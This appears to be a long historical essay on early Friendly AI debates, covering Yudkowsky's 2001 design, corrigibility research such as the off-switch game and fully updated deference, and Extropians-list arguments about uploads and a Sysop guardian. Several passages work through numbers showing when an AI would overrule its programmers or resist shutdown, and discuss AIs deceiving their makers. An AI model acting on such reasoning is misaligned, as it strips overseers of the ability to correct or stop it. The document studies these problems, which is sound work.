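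Aileen asks what to do if every human who became more intelligent also became selfish. The programmer replies that Aileen should look beyond the people who built it and respect all six billion living humans equally. He adds, very tentatively, that it should also value people not yet born, even if all enhanced humans agreed that such people did not matter. He is now putting ordinary human values above those of enhanced humans, so the test he gave a moment earlier no longer settles the question.

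Aileen also doubts that it could follow the advice in a real crisis, because its own reasoning would lead it to believe it was right. The programmer persuades it by comparing the harm each mistake could do. If the AI wrongly gives way, it can probably put things right later, but if it wrongly overrules the programmers, the damage may be impossible to repair. Suppose that giving way by mistake does 1 unit of harm and overruling them by mistake does 1,000. An AI that is 95 per cent sure of itself should still give way, because the expected harm is 0.95 units if it gives way and 50 if it overrules them. It should overrule them only if its chance of being wrong is below about one in a thousand. But it has to measure harm by its own values, and the AI that wanted to rewire its programmer's brain saw no great harm in doing so.

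When Aileen asks whether it should always defer like this, the programmer says the principle will eventually break down as Aileen matures. Yudkowsky was nevertheless "tentatively ready" to call the whole design structurally inescapable. He meant only that the AI should be able to recognise any fault that he himself could imagine.

### A standard taken from all humans

The AI would check each part of its philosophy against the rest, a process Yudkowsky called renormalization. If someone slipped the rule about surnames into the AI, the AI would remove it because no other principle supported it. The AI would also check more superficial principles against deeper ones that did not depend on them, such as a dislike of circular arguments.

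Yudkowsky would have preferred a morality that he could justify without assuming any moral beliefs, one that he could explain even to a rock, but he did not have one. People tend to assume that nothing can be more valid than its cause, and he found this a powerful rule for detecting corrupted goals. But traced back far enough, the causes of any goal predate life and values. The rule then undermines every goal, including whatever goal made it seem worth following. He kept the rule for finding particular errors and admitted that he was "still slightly shaky" on this part.

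The AI's finished philosophy was to rest on traits that humans share. Yudkowsky thought of each person as having three layers. The bottom layer is the complex mental adaptations that nearly everyone has, the middle is abilities and emotional tendencies that vary in strength between people, and the top is individual beliefs and personality. The AI would learn from particular programmers but eventually build only on the lower two layers, which would make its values independent of who programmed it.

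He imagined laying everyone's preferences on top of one another. Each person's selfishness favours a different individual, so the selfish preferences spread thinly across humanity. Preferences for fairness and altruism point the same way in everyone, so they add up, like light waves in a laser. If one child demands a whole candy bar and another wants to split it equally, the fair answer is half each, not a compromise that gives the greedy child three-quarters.

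An upload, by contrast, would have all three layers of one person, including their personality and their selfishness, which other people's selfishness would not cancel out. In theory, this gives the AI an advantage, but only if the process of extracting shared human values works.

### What has to be right at the start

The design can't repair an AI that ignores corrections. If the AI is completely certain of a goal, no evidence will lower that certainty, and near-certainty is almost as bad. With the same programmers as in the earlier calculation, an AI that is 99.99 per cent sure of a goal will still be 99.91 per cent sure after an objection. The AI must also believe that the programmers are more likely to object to wrong goals than to right ones, or it will learn nothing from their objections.

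At first, the AI would believe that its programmers were reliable because they had told it so. Yudkowsky accepted that this was circular but thought it harmless if they were in fact reliable. A more mature AI might read about human self-deception and put the chance that the programmers had overstated everything, including their own reliability, at 0.2 per cent. From then on, nothing they said could make it more than 99.8 per cent sure of anything. A deliberate lie about something basic could be far more damaging, because the AI would have to suspect that they had also lied about how to detect lies. He therefore told programmers never to exaggerate their confidence, even about rules they badly wanted the AI to keep.

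The AI would also need an initial belief that altruism is good and that rationalising is bad. Yudkowsky said it shouldn't matter where this belief came from. He conceded that the AI would need some correct Friendliness content to find the rest, just as a program needs enough working code to begin improving itself. But broken code often crashes or gives obviously wrong results, whereas an AI with the wrong moral starting point might run smoothly and judge its own values to be correct.

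The order of construction matters too. The AI must regard its goals as uncertain before it can resist changes to them, and it must have causal validity semantics before it can rewrite itself. In a footnote, Yudkowsky considered an AI that learned causal validity semantics too late and assigned them only a 10 per cent chance of being correct. It might behave well for ever because it had no better theory to act on, but its makers would have little reason to feel safe.

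But he also thought that a young AI would probably not be intelligent enough to make much use of shapers, so programmers might be unable to test its moral reasoning until it was already capable of rapid self-improvement. LessWrong's summary of the text mentions a partial safeguard called a "controlled ascent", in which the AI agrees to delay that improvement while the programmers catch up. This works only if the AI is already Friendly enough to keep the agreement.

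Yudkowsky proposed a flight recorder in case an AI went wrong and hid it. The recorder would log every input precisely enough for programmers to reconstruct the AI's state at any moment later and search for when it decided to deceive them. He expected this to be too expensive for his institute, at least at first. The recorder would not help much with an AI that was sincerely mistaken, because there would be no such decision to find.

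### Whether different makers would get the same AI

Yudkowsky's ideal was complete convergence, in which every team that decided to build a Friendly AI and got enough right at the start would end up with the same AI. If that was not achievable, he would accept an AI that agreed with nearly everyone on clear cases, carried no greater risk than an upload, and left so little undecided that nobody stood to gain or lose much from it.

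Renormalization doesn't guarantee even that. It removes principles that clash with the rest, but more than one set of principles may be consistent. One AI might care most about total happiness and another about helping the worst off. Each could examine its beliefs, remove the factual errors and approve of what remains. Asking each to judge the other would not settle the matter either.

Grounding values in shared human traits narrows the range but creates other difficulties. Selfishness may cancel out when everyone's preferences are combined, but a widespread liking for revenge against cheats or a preference for humans over other animals would not. Yudkowsky could reply that good shapers would reject the unworthy traits. But then the shapers are deciding which human traits count, so those traits can't serve as an independent check on the shapers. He would have settled basic disagreements about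 fairness by majority, which is also a moral choice.

Anand asked for evidence that people share the traits needed for moral thinking. Yudkowsky cited an essay in which Tooby and Cosmides argue that complex mental adaptations are almost always common to the whole species. He said his theory required only that *some* suitable set of traits exist, and that the AI could find out which. The essay gives a reason to expect that people share the machinery for moral thinking, but they can still disagree however long they reflect, just as people with the same capacity for language speak different languages.

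### When the AI thinks it has learned enough

Researchers now call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) credits Soares and colleagues with introducing the term in 2015, in a paper that showed how hard it is to define goals that produce this behaviour. Much of the later work examines the idea behind Yudkowsky's uncertain supergoals, though it usually studies a robot that does not know what a human wants.

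The best-known example is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether to switch it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that an uncertain robot has a reason to let the human decide, because the human's decision to switch it off is evidence that the plan was bad by the robot's own standards.

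A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this reason can disappear. The plan is worth 10 if the human would want it and −10 if not, and switching off is worth 0. The human makes the wrong decision one time in five.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Expected value of acting without asking | Expected value of letting the human decide |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 6 | 6 |
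| 95% | 9 | 7.5 |

The robot stops deferring once it thinks it is less likely than the human to be wrong. People may be better off if it is right, but if its confidence comes from a flaw in its design, it will ignore them when they most need it to listen. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly reports that the robot's best choice depends on how uncertain it is and how rational the human is. *The Veto Variable* adds that a robot with other ways of learning what people want may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

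Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* extends this last point into a general objection. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment and other subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the article as a reply from Yudkowsky's institute to Russell's research group, but the objection also applies to Yudkowsky's own 2001 design.

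In the article's example, an AI thinks one of three possible goals is the true one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and concludes that the true goal must be one of the other two. It can't tell which, but believes the programmers know. If a compromise between the two remaining goals would score 40 on either, and humans left to themselves would score 60 on the true one, the AI does better by shutting down.

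But it could instead avoid being shut down, study the humans to learn the true goal, and then pursue that goal itself. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of identifying the goal correctly, and would score 95 if right and 0 if wrong. Its expected score is then 85.5, so it resists. With these scores, it would accept shutdown only if its chance of identifying the goal were below about 63 per cent. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain.

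Programmers can't easily avoid this problem by making the true goal impossible to learn. The AI defers to people because it believes they act on the true goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, the AI has no reason to defer to them.

The objection does not apply to an AI certain to learn the right values eventually. Arbital acknowledges that its makers could then let it improve itself as fast as it liked, since a fully informed AI that ignored their protests would be right to do so. The problem arises when the true goal is not among those the AI considers. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI determined to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and unsure only of the colour. It would consult people about the colour, but not about whether to make paperclips.

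Causal validity semantics was supposed to cover such cases by letting the AI doubt its whole design, not just a few details. This improves on the robot in the off-switch game, but the AI must eventually decide which design its makers should have chosen, and if it decides wrongly, it will have the same reason to defend its conclusion. Arbital suggests that the AI would have to believe its conclusions would still be wrong even after it had accounted for the programmers' alarm. Nobody knew how to build a mind that reasoned this way. Aileen's bias towards its programmers was a rough attempt, though Yudkowsky meant the bias to wear off.

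An AI that learns its values may also try to influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, suggests treating such an agent as a series of agents, each using new information to set the next one's values. Each agent may have preferences about what its successor will want. In Yudkowsky's terms, an AI that still gives some weight to a bad goal might avoid asking the question that would show the goal is bad.

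Some recent results are more encouraging, but they cover simpler problems. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies tasks in which a person can reveal their goal to a robot through a single action, without giving anything up. This requires each action to point clearly to one goal, and few moral choices are so easy to interpret. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and colleagues that even an AI with the right goals may resist shutdown if it has information the human lacks. An AI far more intelligent than its makers would often have such information.

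In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that researchers have overstated the danger that an AI will resist shutdown. A theorem by Elliott Thornley describes agents that prevent their own shutdown because they expect to achieve more by staying on. Thorstad objects that this ignores how a request to stop would affect them. An urgent request is evidence that something terrible may happen, and an agent that cares about human wishes will also dislike defying one. He compares this to his dog, which drops disgusting things when told to, though it would rather eat them. Anyone who claims that an AI would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe would have to argue that it badly misunderstood human preferences or hardly cared about them.

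This is a good reply to the claim that almost any imperfect AI would fight to the death. But Thorstad considers only whether an AI would shut down when its actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, and sets aside deception and the repair of safety measures. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would accept correction of any moral error, including one it saw as an improvement. The AI in the second dialogue could hear its programmer's full warning and still expect to make him happier.

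Other researchers have tried to get corrigibility without relying on uncertainty about values. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept changes. Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs of a game, so they would have no reason to prolong their operation. Thorstad points out that this makes the agents less useful. If an agent can press a button that extends a game from two moves to five, it will choose the long and short games equally often, even if it could collect many more coins in the long one.

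### A design without a program

*Creating Friendly AI* contains diagrams, definitions and imaginary conversations, but no working program and no experiments. Its calculations assume an AI that already understands what "Friendly" refers to, what programmers are and why they sometimes make mistakes, and nobody in 2001 could build such a system. Yudkowsky concluded that the finished AI could handle any moral problem a human could, but he called this conclusion "very tentative". He would not have been surprised if it needed correcting, but he expected it to be somewhat better supported in a year or two, once people were building research versions.

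In 2008 Yudkowsky was still not ready to write the code for a Friendly AI. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* defends the unfashionable position of trying to complete an incomplete map of Friendly AI before starting on the code. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) had already replaced his earlier account of what Friendliness is, presenting the new one as an update to the theory. On his homepage, Yudkowsky disowns everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier and tells readers to treat it as the work of "a different person" with the same name. Another version of the page called most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete".

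In 2001 he wanted an AI that would rewrite its goals, and even the design behind them, whenever it found a mistake. His later aim was in some ways the opposite. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he hopes for an AI that never makes a change that might alter its values, with a guarantee that holds through a billion rounds of self-modification. Such an AI would also preserve any error in those values, so its makers would have to get them right before they switched it on. He still did not want programmers to give an AI whatever values they personally thought were good.

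## 2000 to 2002: Eugen Leitl's case for uploads first and against a single guardian

Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose values would not depend on who had programmed it. Eugen Leitl, a regular on the Extropians list, doubted that anyone could build one and objected to the attempt in any case. As Leitl (2000) understood the plan, one machine would reach superintelligence too quickly for anyone to catch up, and would then keep everyone else from following, "effectively becoming a pet god". He wanted large numbers of people to upload themselves before dangerous AI research went ahead. The two men argued about this on and off from September 2000 to June 2002.

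### Why Leitl expected AI to be dangerous

Leitl did not think programmers would ever write a superintelligence by hand. In early September 2000 he named the two routes he considered possible, which were reproducing the brain's development in a computer and using evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms make many varied copies of a program, keep those that do best at some task, and repeat the process. He thought evolutionary algorithms were by far the simpler route, and very unlikely to produce anything friendly.

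Another member, J. R. Molloy, thought breeding would make AIs safer. He suggested that developers could let millions of them compete, delete any that seemed unfriendly, and end up with a docile population. Leitl replied that only the first AI to enter a runaway loop of self-improvement would matter, because it would wipe out the others. A docile population would not help if that one AI was the exception. He also didn't think anyone could contain a useful AI. He argued that advanced AIs would be useful because they were unpredictable, since otherwise a simple algorithm could do their work.

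Leitl also explained why a superintelligence would have no reason to cooperate with humans. Cooperation emerges among agents that deal with one another repeatedly, recognise one another, and measurably benefit. A superintelligence would benefit from humans about as much as a householder benefits from an ant colony three streets away. It would therefore be hostile or indifferent, and Leitl liked neither prospect. But a sufficiently advanced upload would have just as little to gain from ordinary people, so his plan needed some other reason for uploads to treat them well.

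### Immature and mature uploads

Molloy asked Leitl what he meant by "mature uploads", and Leitl distinguished them from immature ones. An immature upload is a detailed emulation of one person's neurons, taken more or less directly from the scan. It may be immortal and have great control over itself and its simulated surroundings, but is otherwise very human. A mature upload has edited that data extensively, or has evolved from it through selection. It needs a fraction of the computing resources and thinks between a thousand and a million times faster than a person.

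Leitl's second definition of mature uploads explains why he cared about maturity: they were a population that could coexist with AIs bred by evolutionary algorithms without being wiped out. The day before, he had said that he knew of no way to make sure AIs stayed friendly. He thought the only thing that might work was to build no AIs by evolutionary methods until mature uploads existed. People would slow the transition, bring as many others across as they could, and then stop holding it back. He stressed the word "might", and did not think that giving up AI altogether could last.

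The uploads that could protect people are different minds from the ones that seem reassuring. An immature upload has a human conscience but could not hold off a superhuman AI. By the time it can, it has rewritten much of itself or its lineage has survived a long competition, and these are the two processes that gave people reason to distrust uploads. Leitl said only that there was "supposedly" a path from one kind to the other.

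Leitl acknowledged that few of the people then alive were likely to take part, and that the rest would depend on the mature uploads' "freely flowing milk of posthuman kindness". They would need that kindness both to protect them from AIs and to keep the uploads from killing them. In a message that Molloy quoted, Leitl doubted that an outsider would notice much difference between competing uploads and AIs. He thought one or two of the uploads might still be human and nice enough to pull the bystanders into a virtual world before going on to become superintelligent.

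Leitl's advice was to avoid being a bystander. He was not really claiming that an uploaded stranger would make a good guardian. The best feature of his plan is that it tried to upload as many people as possible, including those who would never have thought of competing. Den Otter had wanted a head start for himself and was willing to share it with only a few thousand others.

In 2000 Leitl said he would offer uploading to people such as the Amish and upload them by force if they refused, which he admitted was ethically "iffy". He would erase their memory of the event so that they could carry on as before for as long as he could spare the computing power. Molloy supposed, sarcastically, that Leitl would also upload Hitlerists and mass murderers. This is a fair objection, because uploading everybody would include dangerous people, and Leitl described nothing like Lorrey's screening.

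Molloy also objected that no upload existed, and neither did "computronium", the hypothetical material on which mature uploads would run. But Leitl had proposed starting with nematode worms. He thought a large, well-funded project could produce realistic models of individual worms in ten to fifteen years, and that researchers could then work up through fruit flies and mice to people.

### Atkins's slower route

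Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, wanted to begin with living people and improve them gradually. Volunteers would use increasingly integrated hardware and software, first outside the body and later inside it. Atkins thought this was the best way to keep humans involved and to end up with minds that cared about humanity.

Leitl objected that augmentation was slow and technically demanding, that it required risky brain surgery, and that it had to join living tissue to digital equipment, which works in a very different way. The last objection does favour uploading, since engineers could copy a brain without understanding it well. He also thought that in twenty to thirty years, computers with molecular circuits would be powerful enough for someone to breed an AI from scratch, leaving the "cyborg wannabees" behind with everyone else.

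Atkins answered that augmentation had already begun. Many people expected office workers to be online almost continuously by 2009, he argued, and wearable computers would lead to implants. Building an AI was at least as hard technically as augmenting people, and people might have to become more intelligent before they could build one. If so, augmented people would have a head start, because they would have made considerable progress before the AI that Leitl feared could arrive.

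Atkins also assumed that uploads would be friendlier than AIs. Leitl expected competition to eventually make the two indistinguishable, though uploads would probably adapt more slowly because of their "evolutionary ballast". That ballast presumably includes whatever makes an upload care about people. His prediction is therefore a reason to doubt that his own mature uploads would be kind, unless the brakes stayed on long enough to protect them from that competition.

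### What a Sysop would do

Leitl also argued against the guardian that Yudkowsky had offered den Otter in March 2000. Under the Sysop Scenario, a Friendly superintelligence would control the physical hardware on which everyone lives and block any action that would harm someone against their will. It would be a singleton, a single agent able to control what all others do at the highest level. An attempted murder would fail, as a program fails when the operating system refuses its request. Yudkowsky called this refusal an "API error", after the interface through which programs make such requests.

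By March 2001 Yudkowsky had a standing challenge for critics to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but that a Sysop would not allow. Jim Fehlinger quoted it in a reply. Justin Corwin suggested an experiment on simulated minds of roughly human intelligence, most of which would get hurt and all of which he would delete afterwards. Yudkowsky asked how Corwin would like to discover that he was one of those minds.

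Fehlinger worried more about how long the Sysop would last than about what it would forbid. It would have to out-think any possible alliance of its clients for ever, and it might change in some unforeseen way. He asked whether the clients could then vote unanimously to leave. Yudkowsky replied that a Sysop is a Friendly superintelligence that has decided this arrangement is best, and that under enough pressure it would change its mind and let people go. This answers the case of a Sysop whose policy has failed, but Fehlinger had also asked about one that was going "a little dotty", which might not notice that anything was wrong.

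Leitl also doubted that a single guardian could stay single. In September 2000 Yudkowsky asked him what goal would lead a superintelligence to split into competing varieties. Leitl answered that it needed no such goal, because anything that copies itself imperfectly when resources are limited is subject to natural selection, and a Sysop that spread through space would have to copy itself. Yudkowsky had already told another member that a superintelligence could check its copies for errors, perfectly if it used enough computing power. Its parts would all run the same decision-making algorithm and settle tiny differences by compromise or by flipping a coin. He compared the result to a multicellular organism that could not get cancer.

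Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about copying errors. If one copy in a million is faulty and the Sysop makes ten million copies, it should expect about ten faulty ones, and one might be enough to start an evolving population. But if its checks miss only one fault in a billion, the chance that any faulty copy gets through falls to about one in a hundred million. These checks only compare a copy with the original, however, so they would not catch a flaw in the original or a rival that arose among the Sysop's own inhabitants, a possibility Leitl had also mentioned.

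Anders Sandberg made a different case against the Sysop in August 2001. Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's funder, had asked what stable state there could be other than a Sysop or total death. Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who needs accurate information about everybody's preferences and can never get it. He argued that to keep up with a society, the Sysop would have to process about as much information as the society did, and would have to grow whenever anything else became more complex. Either the Sysop would limit everyone's growth, or society would end up inside a system that used most of its resources to monitor itself.

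Sandberg also thought there were probably possible threats that no finite amount of computation could classify as dangerous or safe. A Sysop would have to either forbid everything it could not show to be safe or accept some risk. It might also set off a fatal threat while searching for threats, and kill people who would have survived if it had let them scatter. He preferred a society that kept changing, in which disasters happened and people found countermeasures. He admitted this was messy and hard to analyse. It also requires somebody to survive each disaster, but he questioned the assumption that any technology would be instantly and completely devastating.

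A reply in the same thread repeated that a Sysop would exist only if a Friendly AI judged it best, and that the AI could later change its mind. In December 2001 Yudkowsky gave up explaining the idea. He complained that something in the human brain made people see the Sysop as a tribal chief who granted favours to some people but not others. He declared, in capital letters, that the scenario had nothing to do with Friendly AI, and told everyone to consider it "junked".

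He was right that Friendliness and the Sysop Scenario are logically separate. Friendliness concerns what an AI wants, while the Sysop Scenario is a guess about what a Friendly AI would do if it could control all matter and believed it should. Michael Roy Ames, a supporter, observed that people had "married" the two. Ames (2002), in *Re:fluffy funny or hungry beaver?*, partly blamed *Creating Friendly AI* for presenting a specific design alongside one speculation out of many.

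But critics had some reason to link the scenario to Friendliness. In March 2001 Yudkowsky had called the scenario his prediction, because it followed from Friendliness given how he thought the world worked. Even after dropping it, he told Leitl that anyone building a seed AI had to make it able to serve as a singleton if necessary. People who dislike the idea of a singleton may reasonably object to a machine deliberately designed to be able to act as one.

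### Friendly with a small f

Leitl had complained since October 2000 that "Friendly" meant different things to different people. He wrote that the Nazis thought they were ridding the world of an ancient evil. He told Yudkowsky that if he wanted to impose his own idea of friendliness through an AI, he should call it "Eliezer-Friendly".

Yudkowsky had said that an AI would violate Friendliness if it uploaded unwilling people into a copy of their old surroundings to save computing resources. In *Definitions of friendliness?*, posted to the list in April 2002, Corbin (2002) asked why. He thought everyone would be better off uploaded, whether they realised it or not. They would live much as before, with no chance of dying and probably fewer red lights on the way to work. Leitl thanked him for showing once again that there was no consensus on Friendliness.

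Yudkowsky replied that uploading people without their consent, as an alternative to exterminating them, would be "friendly, but not Friendly". He said the same of an AI that took 99 per cent of the universe for itself and helped the humans who lived in the rest. By that standard, Leitl's plan for the Amish was also friendly but not Friendly. Yudkowsky said he had never claimed that people agreed on the content of Friendliness. He thought they did not have to, because he only needed to get the structure right and the AI would then work out the content. He added that Leitl evidently expected everyone to see a lack of consensus as significant, which meant that people did agree on something.

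This answers the objection as Leitl put it. A child can learn to reason about right and wrong from parents who disagree, and an AI might too. But Yudkowsky had just decided a question of content himself. If the AI is free to work out the answer, it may conclude that Corbin was right, and people who refuse to be uploaded would lose the protection Yudkowsky promised them. If it cannot reach that conclusion, Yudkowsky has fixed part of the content and needs people to accept it.

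The rest of the thread shows how hard the AI's task would be, since even people with much the same interests and reading could not agree on whether consent was the central issue. Robert Bradbury objected to forced uploading because people should direct their own lives. He wrote that he had got out of one womb and was not about to climb back into another without a lot of thought. Atkins asked what a compassionate superintelligence should do about people who were bent on destroying one another and too mad to agree to treatment. He suggested that it might at least keep continually updated scans of them, so that it could restore anyone who died. Corbin thought that failing to do so would be criminal, like leaving castaways adrift on a raft. But castaways usually want to be rescued, and Bradbury was explicitly declining.

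### Whether anyone can predict the growth of a mind

The longest exchange between Leitl and Yudkowsky began on 8 June 2002. Leitl had warned that a very small group would put whatever it regarded as a consensus into a runaway AI and enforce it through a "despot proxy". He admitted that he did not know the details of Yudkowsky's design, which he called an unreadable document of more than 800 kilobytes, but said he was describing constraints that would apply to any controlling machine.

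The first was that nobody could foresee how a self-improving AI would develop. Leitl wrote that any such AI that took off would by default become a "Blight", which would destroy life on Earth as a side effect and then spread through space. He argued that its growth would pass through enormous, uncharted regions of complexity, and that Yudkowsky could not know what happened there because he was not a Power. A month earlier, Leitl had concluded that an AI's constraints must be watertight, because most paths through those regions were not friendly.

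Yudkowsky called this a straw man, because he was relying on the AI to notice and correct its own mistakes, not proposing to constrain its growth.

Yudkowsky's reply answered the claim that prediction was impossible in principle, but it did not show that his own prediction was reliable. People can predict that a strong chess program will beat them without predicting a single move, because they know its goal. But they have also watched such programs win thousands of games, whereas nobody had watched a mind keep its aims while it rewrote itself. Leitl had the same problem, because an immature upload that turned itself into a mature one would also pass through uncharted complexity, and he could not know what it would become.

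### Whose AI it would be

Leitl insisted that if Yudkowsky built an AI, the AI would be his. Yudkowsky answered that a Friendly AI should be an independent moral philosopher, and that nobody should be able to tell from looking at it that its programmer had enjoyed Terry Pratchett's novels.

Leitl argued that if the AI learned people's current ethics and enforced them, society would stagnate, and that if it kept consulting people, its rules would drift under pressure and protect nobody in the long run. Yudkowsky replied that it would do neither, because it would learn how people reach and revise their moral judgements. He added that a Friendly AI, whoever built it, should listen to Leitl if Leitl was the saner of the two.

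If the design works, this answers the charge that the AI must be a proxy for its programmers' opinions. Leitl had also charged that successfully creating a seed AI would itself hugely and irreversibly influence humanity's future. Yudkowsky said that human-level minds should not make the decision to have a singleton, and Leitl pointed out that anyone who builds an entity to make that decision has already made one. Yudkowsky replied only that he would exert no undue influence on it. He never explained who had authorised him to start. He might have said that everybody would die otherwise, but that would justify starting without permission only if there was no time to ask for it, which the two men also disputed.

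### Whether perfect enforcement is evil

Leitl said he objected chiefly to how the rules would be enforced, whatever they were. He held that absolute control and absolute enforcement were "intrinsically evil", regardless of who exercised them. Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He saw no moral difference between stopping a gun from firing and threatening the gunman with life in prison, except that the first worked better and caused less fear and pain. Modern societies outlaw slavery imperfectly, and he could not see why making it impossible would be worse.

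Leitl and Yudkowsky did agree that a guardian should not alter a person's planning so that the thought of an action never arose. Leitl had said that, for his purposes, this was no different from blocking the action. Yudkowsky called it "entirely evil" and asked why anyone would confuse the two.

The comparison with physics leaves out Leitl's fear that a guardian could enforce a mistaken policy, since gravity has no policy. Slavery is a more awkward example than Yudkowsky allowed. In the United States after 1850, federal law required people to help return escaped slaves, and many broke it. A perfect enforcer of that law would have returned every escaped slave. Yudkowsky would say that a Friendly AI would never enforce such a law, and he would be right if it made no serious moral errors, but Leitl did not want to rely on that. He had written that the good thing about enforcing rules by consensus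 was that none of the people involved was omnipotent.

Yudkowsky dismissed the point, saying that a moral system was the same whether it ran on one node or many, and that a group could make moral errors too. This is true, but a group of limited members can resist one another's errors, and their mistakes are easier to reverse. In his own work on human bias, he had accepted that groups are often more trustworthy than individuals. He could argue that a mind without self-serving beliefs needs no outside critics, but that again assumes his design had succeeded. On enforcement, then, Yudkowsky did not answer the practical case against perfect control, although Leitl had not shown that such control is evil in itself.

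### Whether AI research could be slowed

Leitl wanted to reduce the rate of the most dangerous experiments while people were still vulnerable, and to push for technologies that would make them less vulnerable. He considered insect-level AI safe enough to continue. When Corbin argued that someone, somewhere, would build a runaway AI, Leitl objected that Corbin was assuming this was certain and that no one could intervene.

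His policy did not need a perfect ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone builds a fatal AI, and that people remain vulnerable for forty years. The table shows how halving the yearly risk, the period of vulnerability, or both would change their chance of survival.

| Yearly chance of a fatal AI | Chance of getting through 40 years | Chance of getting through 20 years |
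|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 13% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 36% | 60% |

Yudkowsky's best objection to a ban was that it would slow non-profit and university research before commercial research, commercial before military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. A ban that halved the number of projects by closing the careful ones would hardly reduce the yearly risk. He had also predicted in *Creating Friendly AI* that any rules Congress adopted would be completely unworkable. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, considered this neglect of politics a fundamental error. Ames thought it impossible to stop experiments that could run on millions of ordinary computers, and equated giving up AI with suicide.

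On 9 June Leitl said he would address the enforcement of a ban "in due time". Yudkowsky called enforcement the crux of the entire issue. A few days later Rafal Smigrodzki asked how many policemen and soldiers it would take. He preferred Leitl's idea but thought Yudkowsky was right about its feasibility. Smigrodzki got a concrete answer, which Yudkowsky had not (Smigrodzki 2002, *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*).

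Leitl proposed making software vendors liable for insecure systems and breaking up monopolies, so that a runaway AI could take over fewer computers. Governments would monitor network traffic, build the means to cut networks into isolated parts, and keep track of hardware purchases, published research and competent AI researchers. Dangerous work would continue under strict containment. He said these measures guaranteed nothing but would reduce the risk with tolerable drawbacks.

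Smigrodzki replied that most researchers meant to develop AI on local machines, so controls on networks would only slow its spread once it was too late. He argued that a desktop computer would match the human brain by 2020. A ban would then require surveillance of every PC and programmer in the world, which would mean either political union or nuclear war with China and Russia.

Leitl thought the date was bogus. He guessed that the hardware would arrive in 2040 or later, but called his own figure meaningless. He compared AI to genetic engineering with dangerous pathogens, which governments already regulated and which needed experts, special supplies and large facilities. He thought a big AI project would be just as conspicuous, if only because several well-known researchers would suddenly disappear from view. He was closer to the truth than Smigrodzki about the scale of the hardware, since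 companies now train the most capable AI systems in very large data centres, which are hard to hide.

Smigrodzki asked why Leitl was so angry about Yudkowsky's efforts if AI was so far off. Leitl conceded that no current project was a threat, but said he was arguing against the ideas, which might inspire people with a better chance of success. That resolves the contradiction, but it also makes his side of the quarrel much less urgent. Hal Finney had already suggested that both men were assuming rapid progress on little evidence, and that nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might cause serious trouble long before AI did.

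### Whether uploads could arrive first

Yudkowsky repeatedly asked how uploading could come before a seed AI, since uploading required enormous computing power and knowledge of neuroscience. He asked why nobody in the world Leitl described, which had enough computers to run millions of people, had built an AI on a few spare ones in a basement. Leitl replied that people would "obviously" advance the alternatives and prevent the AI.

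Leitl had once described a fuller scenario in an online chat. A small group of uploads would refuse to enhance their own intelligence while they scanned a few million people, suspended them and distributed them across the solar system. After that, they would lift the restraint on enhancement. When Yudkowsky brought this up, Leitl called it an improvised scenario, too idiotic for general discussion, and asked him to stop saying that the uploading would be forcible. He accepted that people who declined might become "godfood", but said they would have made an informed choice. When asked for another scenario, he said he had none because he was just a monkey.

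Leitl gave a better answer in his messages to Smigrodzki. He believed that an AI's abilities would lie in an immense pattern of detail that no programmer could write down. To breed that pattern, researchers would have to repeat part of evolution's billion years of work, which would take a ridiculous amount of hardware. To upload someone, they could copy a pattern that already existed. If he was right, people might be able to run the first uploads well before they could breed an AI, and spare computers in a basement would be no danger.

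That would give uploads a lead only if Leitl was right that nobody could design an AI by more efficient means, and Yudkowsky was trying to design one that way. It also wouldn't speed up the scanning. Leitl never put the argument to Yudkowsky in this form, and on 13 June he described the discussion as "on hold". Smigrodzki said he wished Leitl were right, because he wanted to upload at once, but he was convinced that AI would come first.

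## 2002 to 2004: rival proposals and the revision of Friendliness

Anyone who agreed with Smigrodzki that AI would come first had to decide what the AI should want. Yudkowsky's 2001 design left most of that for the AI to work out, and two other researchers thought this was a mistake. Ben Goertzel, who was building an AI system called Novamente, doubted that a self-improving mind would keep any values centred on humans, and proposed more general ones. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, wanted the law to make developers reward their AIs only for human happiness. In 2004 Yudkowsky changed his plan to rely on predicting what people would want if someone improved their minds. This raised much the same problem as improving an upload.

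### Why Goertzel expected human-centred values to be lost

Goertzel had called Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But in *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) argued that it put the wrong kind of goal at the top of an AI's hierarchy of values. He pictured such a hierarchy as having a few general values at the top and many particular rules below. Nearly all human cultures value human life, for example, but they disagree about capital punishment. Yudkowsky wanted to start from a fairly specific value, being good to humans, and derive everything else from it. Goertzel thought that complex minds naturally put their most abstract ideas at the top, so an AI that kept rewriting itself would soon rearrange its values and might stop valuing being good to humans.

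He also sorted values by how easily programmers could build them in. A program can measure how many new patterns it has created, or how varied they are, and Novamente had a component called a PleasureNode that rewarded it for such things. But a newly built AI would have no concept of life or happiness. To teach it happiness, its teachers would have to reward it in the presence of happy people until it formed the concept, and by then its mind might be too complicated to adjust reliably.

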